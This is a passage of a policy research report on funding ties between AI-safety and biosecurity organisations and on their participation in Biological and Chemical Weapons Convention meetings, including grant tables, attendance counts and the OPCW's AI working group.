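| CAIS | $5.16m (November 2022), $1.43m (February 2023), $4.03m (April 2023), $1.87m (October 2023) | $12.5m |
| SecureBio | $1.42m (undated), $0.57m (about 2023), $4m (November 2024), $3.43m (about 2025), $0.04m (March 2025), $0.02m (undated) | $9.5m |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5.12m (about 2024) | $5.1m |
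| GovAI | $3m (February 2025) | $3.0m |

The totals are minimums because NTI and SecureBio did not announce the amounts of two other grants, one to NTI in July 2018 for an index of countries' health security and a multi-year one to SecureBio's AI team in 2025. The entries for NTI in 2021 and for GovAI come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the donor's records, *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Reduction (2021)* and *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. The site marks the NTI copy as having failed a source check, so that figure is the least certain, though removing it would change little.

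The two established biosecurity organisations received about $63.5 million between them, five times as much as CAIS. The donor began supporting them in 2017, five years before its first listed grant to CAIS and long before chatbots could answer questions about virology. It was interested in both biosecurity and AI safety from early on and only later found that they overlapped, so it was not using AI-safety money to gain influence in these institutions.

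IBBIS has no grant of its own in the table. NTI's biological programme employed Millett as a consultant until IBBIS became a separate legal entity, so IBBIS probably benefited indirectly from the donor's support for NTI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, profiles IBBIS in *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* and relates IBBIS's work to its own report on catastrophic biological risks. IBBIS therefore has the attention of other private donors.

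CAIS lost a shared donor. The donor's support began with Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Two more grants followed within five months, described in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. Open Philanthropy then ended the relationship with *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*, which provided about one year of operating money.

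That year, and with it the donor's support for CAIS, should have ended around October 2024, about six months before CAIS and SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Work on the test may well have begun while both groups still had the donor's money, and the donor may have helped them meet, but it was not paying CAIS to stay in the partnership at the end. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that a tie between an AI-safety nonprofit and a biosecurity group can outlast a common funder, at least long enough to finish a paper.

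### Who paid for the virology test

The companies whose models the test examines helped pay for its development through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum provided its support through the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants for research on the safety of advanced AI. The fund also supported Nemesys Insights, a research company, in producing about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Publication of the prompts had to wait for a review of whether they were themselves dangerous.

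Industry money could have biased the virology test, but the direction of any bias is unclear. A company might want low scores to avoid pressure for restrictions, or high scores to advertise its model. SecureBio and CAIS published a result that strengthened the case for restrictions, so the funding evidently did not prevent an awkward finding.

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 for a related study of how well virologists do on the test when they work as a group. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The study presumably produced the group baseline that o3 matched, contrary to the forecasts of a panel of experts. The grant was about 0.4% of SecureBio's known total from Open Philanthropy, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to its influence.

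The filing affects any measure of ties based on the database. A search limited to biosecurity would miss the $37,000, even though the money went to a biosecurity nonprofit for a study of virologists. The same search would count all $4 million of Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*, although general support can pay for anything SecureBio does, including its AI team. It would also count the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's $5.1 million, although the centre gives AI equal prominence. The labels may reflect which of the donor's teams approved a grant more than who did the work. Adding up grants by recipient, as in the table, avoids this problem but still can't show how a recipient divided the money.

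### Whether one donor makes the ties less independent

The same donor, which has strong views on whether AI makes an engineered epidemic more likely, has given NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre at least $17 million each. The two organisations have different staff and histories, but a journalist who asked both about that risk and found that they agreed might not have two independent opinions.

A donor can make a view more prominent without changing anyone's mind, by choosing groups that already hold it and helping them grow. Open Philanthropy wrote, in explaining its 2017 grant to NTI, that it funded groups that "share some of our priorities". Most philanthropy works like this, and it is a reason not to treat agreement among one donor's grantees as fully independent confirmation.

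Donors can also influence what grantees work on. The Johns Hopkins centre planned to devote about a third of its funding and staff time to global catastrophic risks and the rest to general health security, so it kept much of its own agenda. Open Philanthropy, the donor, acknowledged that it ranked work on catastrophic risks higher than the centre did. It was not particularly worried, because the two would choose priorities together, which gave the donor a say in the centre's research questions.

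A grantee may also avoid criticising the donor or another group the donor supports. A biosecurity scholar who thinks AI-safety groups exaggerate might decide that saying so in print is not worth the trouble. Such silence leaves no record, so it would be hard to show whether it happens.

The main reply is that biosecurity groups had few other funders. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grants, it believed that the field had little independent policy research and that NTI's biosecurity programme was unlikely to attract substantial general support from anyone else during the grant. Without Open Philanthropy, some of the ties might not exist at all, rather than being more independent.

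Government money can also create dependence. Open Philanthropy argued that relying on American government grants had limited the Johns Hopkins centre's independence and its effect on policy, and had taken up senior staff's time with fundraising and administration. About $1.5 million a year of the $16 million was meant to let staff stop taking on projects they considered less important. The donor also hoped the centre would make more candid recommendations. This seems plausible, because a centre that depends on contracts from the agencies it studies has good reason to avoid criticising them.

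However, this account comes from the donor, which has an interest in how its grant is seen, although the recipient's staff checked the text. The grant of $16 million over three years comes to about $5.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy expected the centre's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so it would be supplying roughly two thirds of the new budget. This would reduce the centre's dependence on government but make it heavily dependent on one private donor.

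The exchange may still have been worthwhile. Most of the grant was unrestricted, so the centre could choose its projects from year to year, which a government contract rarely allows. That freedom is greatest early in the grant and shrinks as renewal approaches. The centre received further grants in 2019 and 2023, so it has had a continuing reason to keep the donor satisfied.

Smaller organisations face the more basic risk of losing a donor altogether. ALTER had to return most of $320,000 from the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*. The fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. At the end of 2024 ALTER was short of money again. By mid-2026 it expected its basic costs to be covered until the end of 2028, mainly by Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor interested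 in extreme risks. A group in this position can hardly turn down a donor for also funding too many of its partners.

Other private donors in this field are smaller or have ties of their own. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, Sentinel Bio advised an outside donor to give the Johns Hopkins centre $1.08 million. That is less than 3% of what the centre has received through Open Philanthropy. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in a single year. Its call for proposals described the AI-related studies it most wanted, such as tests of whether models can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens. Applicants could propose other work, but they had good reason to consult the list first.

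Coefficient Giving changed its name to reflect a plan to advise many wealthy donors instead of working mainly with one. Having more donors should make grantees' income safer, since one family's change of mind would matter less. It would do less to make grantees' views independent if the new donors all relied on the same staff to choose grants.

Outsiders could judge the problem better if organisations published the share of their income that comes from each source. Anyone can work this out for the Johns Hopkins centre in 2017 from the donor's account. Mueller and Donoughe name SecureBio's funders for 2025 but not the amounts, so readers cannot tell whether Coefficient Giving supplies a tenth of the AI team's budget or most of it.

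## Who attends the Biological Weapons Convention meetings

The United Nations publishes the names of people who register for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meetings in Geneva. These lists are a different kind of evidence from a shared donor or former employee, which two organisations can have without their staff ever meeting. Governments run the meetings, so an AI-safety group cannot arrange one for itself.

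### What a nongovernmental body may do

Only governments negotiate at Biological Weapons Convention meetings, and they decide by consensus. Nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) may register staff, watch the public sessions and hold side events. They may also speak if the programme includes an informal session for NGO statements. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists statements by VERTIC, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the consultancy BioSecure at an earlier meeting, along with a joint NGO statement.

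Governments submit working papers to set out their proposals and positions. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 44, all from states or groups of states.

Much of the bargaining also takes place in meetings closed to NGOs. Since 2023 a working group of BWC members has been preparing proposals to strengthen the convention. At its August 2026 session the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, divided the hardest issues among small groups of delegates. According to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), these groups met behind closed doors for most of two days and reported back to the full meeting only briefly. Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events' reports under an NGO registration, relied on those summaries and on what delegates told him privately, which still gave him more information than the UN's video stream would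 have.

A specialist can gain more access by joining an official delegation. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2025) for the working group's August 2025 session includes Una Jakob of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt as a German delegate. Jean Pascal Zanders, who runs the chemical and biological weapons programme of the Pugwash Conferences, attended as an adviser to the European Union. An AI-safety researcher could do the same only if a government wanted their advice.

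### Three yearly meetings without a debate

In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the yearly Meeting of States Parties did little except arrange the next year's sessions. Each time, Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part, so the members lacked the consensus they needed to adopt rules of procedure. They could not hold a debate without those rules.

*The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a collection of reports from CBW Events, describes the most recent attempt. On 15 December 2025 the chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting for 20 minutes so that delegates could look for a solution, but they took 90 minutes and did not find one. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, but under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to block agreement.

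In this dispute, "observers" seems to mean mainly international organisations and states outside the convention. According to UNODA's draft report, the European Union and the World Health Organization "applied for observer status", while 30 NGOs and research institutes "attended". On paper, the NGOs had a more settled status that day than the World Health Organization, but they still lost their chance to speak.

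The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) included an informal session for NGO statements on Tuesday 16 December, but the session almost certainly did not take place. The members never adopted the programme, and the meeting closed on Monday evening. Meyer used the two remaining days for informal consultations on the working group's draft, since the UN had already paid for the room and interpreters. Neither UNODA's draft report nor CBW Events mentions an NGO session. Some NGOs may have met delegates privately, but that would not have presented their views to all the members.

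Many governments submitted the speeches they would have given, and these became working papers. NGOs did not have this option. An NGO that had sent someone to Geneva to read a three-minute statement on AI would have had only that person's name in the official record.

### Counting the December 2025 participants

UNODA's *Provisional list of participants* (2025) for the December meeting has 30 nongovernmental bodies with 151 entries. Five names appear twice, which leaves 146.

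Under a narrow definition, two AI-safety groups registered people. The Safe AI Forum registered two, a senior AI policy researcher and a research fellow. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works on how international institutions should handle advanced AI, registered six. Together they account for eight of the 146 names, the same number as the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) alone.

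A broad count also includes two people from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and one from the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), for a total of four groups and eleven people, or about one in thirteen. Both additions are debatable. The two people from the Centre manage biosecurity policy, so their attendance is evidence that a bridging organisation takes part in the BWC, not that AI specialists do. ALTER sent its founder, David Manheim, and has worked on how Israel might join the convention. Israel is not a member, and its own diplomats had to apply for observer status.

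The narrow count also has a weakness, because six of its eight people come from the Simon Institute, a think tank whose name and interest in long-term governance extend beyond AI. A strict reader could exclude it, leaving one group and two people. Almost any statement about AI-safety groups at this meeting therefore depends on whether one counts the Simon Institute as an AI-safety group.

Several organisations prominent in work on AI and biology did not register under their own names, including SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Future of Life Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). SecureBio's disputed classification changes many other tallies, but it makes no difference here because SecureBio is absent. NTI had sent ten people to Geneva four months earlier, so its absence does not indicate weak ties to the convention.

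The list also shows who registered, and some of those people may not have attended. UNODA issued it on the opening day and asked for corrections. Anyone who planned to arrive on the Tuesday would have missed the meeting, which had already ended. Those who did attend did not necessarily talk to anyone outside their own group.

### People registered with another organisation

Counting attendees by organisation is unreliable when one body registers people who work for others. The clearest case is INHR, whose own staff in August 2025 included a human rights officer and an AI programme officer. It had 15 people on the December list, but judging by their job titles, only three worked for INHR. The table sorts the other twelve.

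| Guests' usual field | People in INHR's delegation |
|---|---|
| AI industry | Anthropic's head of global affairs; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Philanthropy | Christian Ruhl of Open Philanthropy |
| Biosecurity | Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins centre; Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety centre |
| Policy and arms control | One researcher each from RAND and SIPRI |
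| Biotechnology | Two people from the company Ailurus Bio; one from iGEM, the student engineering competition |
| Other | Nicole Wheeler of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency; a retired Indian general |

INHR's delegation therefore included people from an AI developer, an AI industry body, a major donor and two established biosecurity centres, but a count of organisations by name would show only "INHR". A search for the guests' employers would also miss some, because UNODA printed the Frontier Model Forum as the "Foundation Model Forum" and listed Ruhl under Open Philanthropy a month after it was renamed Coefficient Giving.

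None of the twelve guests works for an AI-safety nonprofit, so including them raises the number of attendees from the AI industry but doesn't change either count of AI-safety groups. The mix of Chinese, American, British and Indian guests suggests that INHR brought them together for a dialogue or panel. If so, their shared registration may reflect that one event rather than a lasting group.

Including AiXist as an AI group could make the broad count too high. Its name suggests an interest in AI, and its four registrants would raise the total from eleven people to fifteen. But three of the four also appear under the Middle East Treaty Organization, which campaigns for a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, so most of the increase would be arms-control campaigners with a second affiliation.

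Some people also move between official and nongovernmental roles. Peter Babigumira Ahabwe attended the August 2025 session in Uganda's delegation, as an adviser to its health ministry. He was one of three "friends of the chair" for science and technology, who lead informal talks on a topic and help turn them into text. In December UNODA listed him as a director of Nuo Bioscience, a biosecurity nonprofit. Anyone counting only that entry would mistake a leader of the science talks for an ordinary NGO delegate. His two roles also gave Nuo, which had six entries, an unusually direct connection to the negotiation.

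Six people on the nongovernmental list had "AI" in their job title or the name of their programme. Three worked for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in conflicts, two for INHR and only one for an AI-safety nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum, so diplomats could discuss AI at the meeting without going to an AI-safety group. The true number of AI specialists is probably higher, because UNODA gave no titles for the Simon Institute's staff.

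### The August 2025 session

Four months earlier, at the working group's two-week session, no AI-safety group had registered under its own name.

| | Working group, August 2025 | Yearly meeting, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nongovernmental bodies | 28 | 30 |
| Entries for their staff and guests | 83 | 151 |
| AI-safety groups, narrow count | None | 2 groups, 8 people |
| AI-safety groups, broad count | None | 4 groups, 11 people |
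| AI-safety staff found in another body's delegation | 1 | None |

The last row lists one person, Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, whom NTI included in its delegation of ten. Jaime Yassif led the delegation, and half its members came from outside NTI. These guests included Wheeler, who would register with INHR in December, and a director of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. One of NTI's planned side events was on AI and the life sciences, so guests who could speak on both subjects were useful to it.

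NTI's delegation is a good example of how a bridging organisation works. Concordia AI did not need to register separately, and Tse could take part alongside people whom delegates already knew. But this kind of access depends on the host, and neither NTI nor Tse was on the December list.

Two lists from the same year are too few to show that the rise from no groups to four is part of a trend. The lists also come from different kinds of meeting, and the number of entries for all nongovernmental bodies nearly doubled between them. The yearly meeting came immediately after another week of the working group, so a group with a limited travel budget could attend both in one trip.

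Sixteen of the bodies registered in December had also registered in August, but none of the four groups in the broad count had. VERTIC sent the same six people both times. All six of the IBBIS staff from August returned in December with two colleagues, and three of the four Johns Hopkins researchers at the December meeting had also been there in August. These people could continue conversations they had begun four months before. The AI-safety delegates might have known some of the diplomats from elsewhere, but the lists don't show any of them at the August session.

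### AI-safety groups as hosts in August 2026

By August 2026 two AI-safety groups were helping to run side events. UNODA lists twelve events for that session, three of them mainly about AI. The page names speakers, not participants, so it can't be used to repeat the count from the 2025 lists. It is better evidence of active involvement than those lists, though, because an organiser has to choose a subject and persuade people to come.

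The Simon Institute held a briefing on 20 August about advanced AI and biological risk. The speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins centre. Tom Inglesby, the centre's director, was the only speaker from a biosecurity body, and none came from an AI-safety nonprofit. The briefing gave government delegates a chance to question American and Chinese developers together, which few delegates could have arranged themselves.

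The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that three of the four speakers worked for organisations that build the models under discussion. They know the most about unreleased tests, but they also have an interest in how governments respond. In its announcement, the institute said that AI was "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misuse. This claim is stronger than the laboratory trial with 153 novices supports, although the trial used older models. The institute also promised to cover what the evidence does not yet show.

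The briefing ran from 9:00 to 9:45 a.m., at the same time as an event on the biosafety workforce. Most other events ran for an hour and a half over lunch. CBW Events reports that several delegations had only one person available most of the time and that some small delegations could not follow all the closed talks that week. The early start avoided a clash with those talks, but a lone diplomat with a full day ahead might well have skipped the briefing.

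AI Safety Asia, the other AI-safety group, ran a simulation with UNODA on 17 August. Teams of diplomats, who needed no technical background, had to respond to a fast-moving health emergency involving AI and biotechnology, then discuss how it related to current BWC debates. One of the four speakers worked for the convention's secretariat. The European Union paid for the series that included the simulation. Working with UNODA gave the group an official partner and a place in a continuing programme, which are hard for a newcomer to get alone.

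By comparison, the Johns Hopkins centre organised its event that week with the governments of Panama and Peru. The subject was mirror biology, research on molecules, and perhaps one day organisms, that are mirror images of those in nature. The panel included Ahabwe, Panama's Grisselle Rodríguez and Peru's Angel Horna, all of whom had led informal talks for the working group, as well as an official from the World Health Organization. The organisers proposed ways for the BWC to deal with mirror biology through its planned science body and members' yearly declarations about their laboratories.

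The Johns Hopkins centre was in a stronger position than the Simon Institute, even though the AI briefing had better-known companies on its panel. The centre had governments as co-hosts, and its panellists knew the draft text in detail. If they found its proposals convincing, they could raise them in the negotiation the next day, which the AI developers could not do.

UNIDIR held three events during the same session. One covered changes in the biotechnology industry since the pandemic. Another drew on the experience of other scientific advisory bodies, including the one that serves the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The third covered practical tools for preventing misuse and assessing risk, with speakers from RAND, the World Health Organization, the University of Hamburg, VERTIC and IBBIS. None of the speakers came from an AI-safety nonprofit, although the subject of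 the third event would have suited one.

### The American proposal for verification by AI

The most prominent AI proposal at the BWC came from the US government. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that he wanted to control biological weapons with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", meaning one that checks whether states keep their promises. The United States held a side event on the idea on 15 December 2025, which Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary for arms control, attended. CBW Events took his presence as a sign of high-level interest but reported that many aspects of the idea were unresolved.

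Guthrie has raised two objections. A shared system might have to learn from information that governments keep secret, which could then leak. People also usually cannot see how an AI system reached its answer, so a government accused of cheating would have good reason to dispute the finding. Neither objection rules out a more modest role, such as sorting published documents for human analysts.

The shortage of data may be a more basic problem. BWC members are supposed to submit yearly declarations on relevant laboratories and activities, and a record 117 of the 189 members had done so by early December 2025. But it is broadly agreed that these declarations lack the detail needed to judge compliance. A better model would not supply the facts that governments left out.

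American plans seem to have become more cautious. The United States and Germany held another event in August 2026, which they said was about using AI to help implement the convention. They distinguished uses that are practical in the near term from those that must wait for more mature models and more data. In the working group, the United States has tried to confine talks on verification to the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction, and has questioned the words "legally binding". A government can want both better tools and few new obligations without contradiction, but without a right to inspect, there would be limited evidence for an AI system to analyze.

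AI-safety groups usually warn that AI could help people make biological weapons, whereas the United States hopes it could help catch governments that do. The groups have relevant knowledge, since they study when people can rely on a model whose reasoning they cannot inspect. There is no sign that any of them helped shape the US proposal, and Guthrie writes that its origin is unclear to outsiders.

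### Whether any AI-safety proposal reached the draft

The working group's draft report contains the recommendations that members hope to adopt. CBW Events' accounts of the 2025 and 2026 sessions do not trace any of its wording to an AI-safety group. Guthrie attributes amendments to governments, and the chair built the text partly on the work of the friends of the chair. An NGO could still have suggested wording to a government or a friend of the chair without anyone else knowing.

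Any influence AI-safety groups had on the draft would be hard to see. In August 2025 several delegates asked for "technology-agnostic" text and cautioned against naming particular technologies, so that the text would still make sense when those technologies are out of date. The convention itself names no technologies, and Guthrie notes that many analysts think this is why it still covers the life sciences. If an AI-safety group persuaded a government to act, its concern might therefore appear in the draft as a general sentence about new developments.

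Opening the August 2026 session, Meyer mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He argued that members needed to close the gap between such abilities and their own capacity to prevent misuse. He may have learned of this work from the news, the secretariat or his own advisers, so his remarks are not evidence that an AI-safety group had briefed him.

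The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, show how outside work can get into the draft. Tianjin University's biosafety centre developed them with partners that included the Johns Hopkins centre, and China took them up. At the 2022 review conference, the United States also wanted the members to endorse them. By December 2025 it objected to a paragraph that endorsed them and mentioned no other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference. China had by then accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse", while Iran preferred "take note".

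University researchers had therefore produced a text that governments argued over word by word, which no AI-safety group appears to have done at the BWC. This took several years and the sponsorship of a powerful state, China. That sponsorship may also have become a liability, since the United States now finds it harder to accept a text associated with China. An AI-safety group seeking a government sponsor would have to consider which other governments its choice might put off.

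### A future route through the science body

The part of the draft most relevant to AI-safety groups would create a permanent body to review science and technology for the BWC. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a large group open to all members and a smaller committee of up to 25 experts. Governments would nominate the experts, who would serve as individuals, not government representatives. Temporary groups could examine particular topics, and AI would be an obvious candidate.

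An AI-safety researcher could sit on the committee only if a government nominated them. The committee would have up to 25 seats for about 190 member countries, so most countries would have none, and a government with one chance to nominate someone would probably choose a biologist. An AI-safety researcher seems more likely to get a place in a temporary group on AI. Experts would also have to declare conflicts of interest. This could matter for anyone from an organisation such as SecureBio, which licenses its tests to AI developers. The member countries have not settled what should happen to an expert who fails to declare a conflict.

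Observers could attend with written permission from the body's chair. The February 2026 draft required them to be citizens of BWC member states, and Australia questioned whether this should apply to people from other international bodies. If the rule is kept, an Israeli from ALTER could attend as an observer only if they were also a citizen of a member state.

Guthrie worries that too few of the diplomats drafting these rules understand how scientific advice works. Before 2022, several people and organisations had worked hard to explain it to delegates, but by February 2026 routine changes of posting had left perhaps a handful of people in the room who had heard those explanations. A single good briefing on AI may not have a lasting effect either, since many of the diplomats who heard the Simon Institute's speakers in August 2026 will have left Geneva within a few years.

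### The sessions of December 2026

The secretariat marks draft text green when members have agreed to it formally and yellow when they have agreed to it in informal talks. Green and yellow text made up about 60% of the draft at the start of the February 2026 session, 75% at its end and 93.5% by late August.

These percentages make agreement seem closer than it is. Members accept each paragraph provisionally, and none of it binds them unless they later accept the whole text. The remaining text also contains some of the hardest disputes, including the effect of economic sanctions on trade in biological materials, the powers of the yearly meeting and the role of consensus itself. Russia and Iran have raised most of the recent objections. The United States has raised others, including one to letting donors that are not BWC members pay into a proposed assistance fund.

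As of October 2026, the working group has five days left, from 7 to 11 December, so the outcome is still open. The yearly meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set dates for the 2027 review conference, which would have to adopt whatever the working group recommends. If Russia repeats its objection to observers, NGOs could lose their statement session for a fourth year.

A failure to agree would affect AI-safety groups as well as governments. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates are already asking whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could support investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they require. VERTIC has experience preparing investigators,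 so it would be useful there immediately. An AI-safety group that had only just become familiar with the BWC would need new contacts and a new reason for governments to consult it.

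## Chemists and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nearly all the scientists who have visibly helped AI-safety groups with weapons risks are biologists. AI-safety groups may have weaker ties with chemists, or people may have looked harder for biologists. Comparing chemists and biologists on one kind of tie at a time gives a better idea of which is true.

### Staff, tests and joint papers

The gap is clearest in benchmarks. SecureBio alone has produced several for biology. The only obvious chemistry benchmark from an AI-safety nonprofit is part of WMDP, the Center for AI Safety's multiple-choice test. The public version has 408 chemistry questions, about a third of the number on biology. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges the imbalance. AI companies may have better private chemistry tests.

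Whether AI-safety nonprofits employ fewer chemists than biologists depends on how one classifies SecureBio. A trained virologist leads its AI team, and no chemist appears to hold a similar post there or at an AI-safety nonprofit. But SecureBio's stated purpose is biosecurity, and excluding it removes most of the examples of biologists on staff, leaving little to compare. Chemists are also easy to miss because many staff pages list job titles but not fields of study.

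The joint papers in biology include the virology test and the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Chemistry seems to have no similar trial. Its nearest joint paper is the one on AI and disarmament, in which Marc-Michael Blum wrote the section on chemical weapons, but the AI specialists wrote about military AI. Biology's lead comes from only a handful of papers, so one or two good chemistry papers would remove much of it.

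Some chemical questions go to biosecurity specialists instead of chemists. SecureBio's work for Anthropic and the European Commission, for instance, covers both chemical and biological threats. Using one organization for both is convenient for the clients, but a virologist may not be a good judge of whether advice about chemistry is correct. SecureBio may have brought in chemists for this work without announcing it.

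### An alarm that chemists raised themselves

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) connected drug researchers directly with arms control, and none of its authors came from an AI-safety nonprofit. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked for a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Their co-authors were Cédric Invernizzi of a Swiss government laboratory and Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological weapons at King's College London. Invernizzi's laboratory had invited the company to a conference on new technology and the weapons treaties, and in preparing for it, Urbina and Ekins checked whether their software could serve harmful ends. It readily generated large numbers of toxic molecules. They admitted that they had not thought seriously about misuse before. They made none of the molecules, so the exercise is evidence that software can suggest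 dangerous molecules, but not that it can help anyone produce one.

### How scientific advice works at the OPCW

The OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), already has the kind of permanent science body that BWC members are still negotiating. Its Scientific Advisory Board assesses scientific developments that could affect the convention. Board members follow a code of conduct, and the Board describes its advice as free from political influence (OPCW, 2024).

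The Board was interested in AI before the public debate about chatbots began. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this interest to a 2012 report that noted the growth of chemical databases. Participants at a 2017 workshop in Brazil discussed uses of AI, and in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, the Board spent two days on AI in chemistry.

The OPCW's Director-General can ask for a temporary working group when a subject needs closer study. Hotchkiss and Clapham, who work at the OPCW, explain that such a group combines Board members with outside experts and often lasts two years. The Director-General sets its terms of reference in consultation with its chair. Outside experts therefore have no say in whether the group is formed and little say in which questions it must answer.

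The working group on AI had only one year, from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Three of its 15 members sat on the Board and the other 12 came from outside. Several are working chemists, such as Matthew Gaunt of Cambridge and Jason Hein of the University of British Columbia. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consultancy Accenture chaired the group. It heard 26 presentations: three from OPCW staff, ten from its own members and 13 from invited experts. The table sorts the members and the 14 listed speakers by employer.

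| Type of organisation | Members | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| University or military academy | 9 | 6 |
| Company | 3 | 6 |
| State body, armed forces or international agency | 2 | 1 |
| Other nonprofit | 1 | 1 |
| AI-safety nonprofit | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

The two "other" nonprofits are CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, and an Italian security foundation. Google DeepMind provided a member and a speaker, and IBM and Nvidia each provided a speaker. The OPCW thus got its AI expertise from companies and universities. Someone on the list could have an unlisted post at an AI-safety group, since the OPCW gives only one or two affiliations for each person.

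The terms of reference allowed for members with expertise in "AI ethics and governance", so they did not exclude AI-safety researchers. They also included the question of which existing safeguards and governance frameworks could help prevent misuse. AI-safety groups regularly publish on these subjects, but there is no sign that any offered to help or that the OPCW asked them to.

Outsiders also had little time to respond to the group's work. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), which covers a June meeting in Shanghai, is dated September. The *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) is dated 2 December, less than a month before the group's mandate ended.

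### What the working group recommended

The group published its final report in March 2026, with 16 recommendations. Half concern how the OPCW could use AI itself or prepare its staff to use it. For example, the group wants software that turns member states' declarations into searchable data, with experts checking the results. It also wants a secure chatbot for staff and simulations of chemical plants for training inspectors.

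The group's account of the dangers resembles what AI-safety groups and biologists say about viruses. The group warns that tools for planning chemical work could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It also expects automated laboratories to reduce the need for tacit knowledge, which would make some traditional signs of a weapons programme less reliable. But the group deliberately avoided "speculative or long-term technological possibilities", which many AI-safety groups exist mainly to study.

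The group recommends that the OPCW strengthen its relationships with outside bodies, and mentions work on AI safety and NGOs as possible areas. It also recommends partnerships between AI developers, chemists and arms-control experts. However, it suggests drawing up a list of warning signs of misuse through workshops with experts from member states, so an AI-safety researcher would probably need a government's support to attend.

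The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so the group did not rely on the private donors who support much of the work on AI and biology.

### The AI research challenge

The OPCW also paid researchers directly. In July 2024 it opened a €260,000 competition for AI systems it could use in its own work (OPCW, 2024). Researchers from any member state had less than six weeks to apply. Four teams won funding, which would be €65,000 each if split equally.

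In *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) report the number of teams but don't name them, so it is uncertain whether any of the four came from an AI-safety group. It would be surprising if one did, because the competition rewarded people who could build software for the OPCW, whereas most AI-safety groups test other people's models or write about policy.

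### AI-safety groups at the 2025 conference

CWC members hold a yearly Conference of the States Parties in The Hague, which NGOs need governments' permission to attend. According to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties*, OPCW staff compile the applications and member states vet them through the General Committee, which organises the session. Under the OPCW's registration rules, an approved organisation can register only the people it named in its application. Chemists also have another way to attend. Three bodies representing the chemical industry and scientists attended the November 2025 session under a separate decision.

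The OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Governmental Organisations at the Thirtieth Session* (2025) lists 132 NGOs, more than four times as many as registered for the BWC meeting in Geneva a few weeks later. Only one, AiXist, is recognisably an AI-risk group. The counts for Geneva left AiXist out because most of its people there also registered with an arms-control campaign. But the profile AiXist gave the OPCW fits the definition of an AI-safety nonprofit, describing a consortium founded to reduce existential risks from AI, particularly where AI combines with weapons. A count that includes AiXist in The Hague should therefore include it in Geneva too.

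| AI-safety groups | Geneva, December 2025 (30 bodies) | The Hague, November 2025 (132 bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, without AiXist | 2 | 0 |
| Narrow count, with AiXist | 3 | 1 |
| Broad count, without AiXist | 4 | 0 |
| Broad count, with AiXist | 5 | 1 |

The broad count adds no groups in The Hague, because neither the Centre for Long-Term Resilience nor the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience is on the list. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is listed, but it is a biosecurity body and did not count as an AI-safety group in Geneva either. Under any of these counting rules, AI-safety groups had a smaller presence at the chemical meeting than in Geneva.

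The comparison has two weaknesses. The OPCW lists organisations and contact people but not full delegations, so an AI-safety researcher who came as another body's guest would not appear. The list also records the organisations that governments approved on the opening day, not necessarily those that attended. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) states that 132 NGOs attended, exactly the number approved, so quite possibly nobody checked who came.

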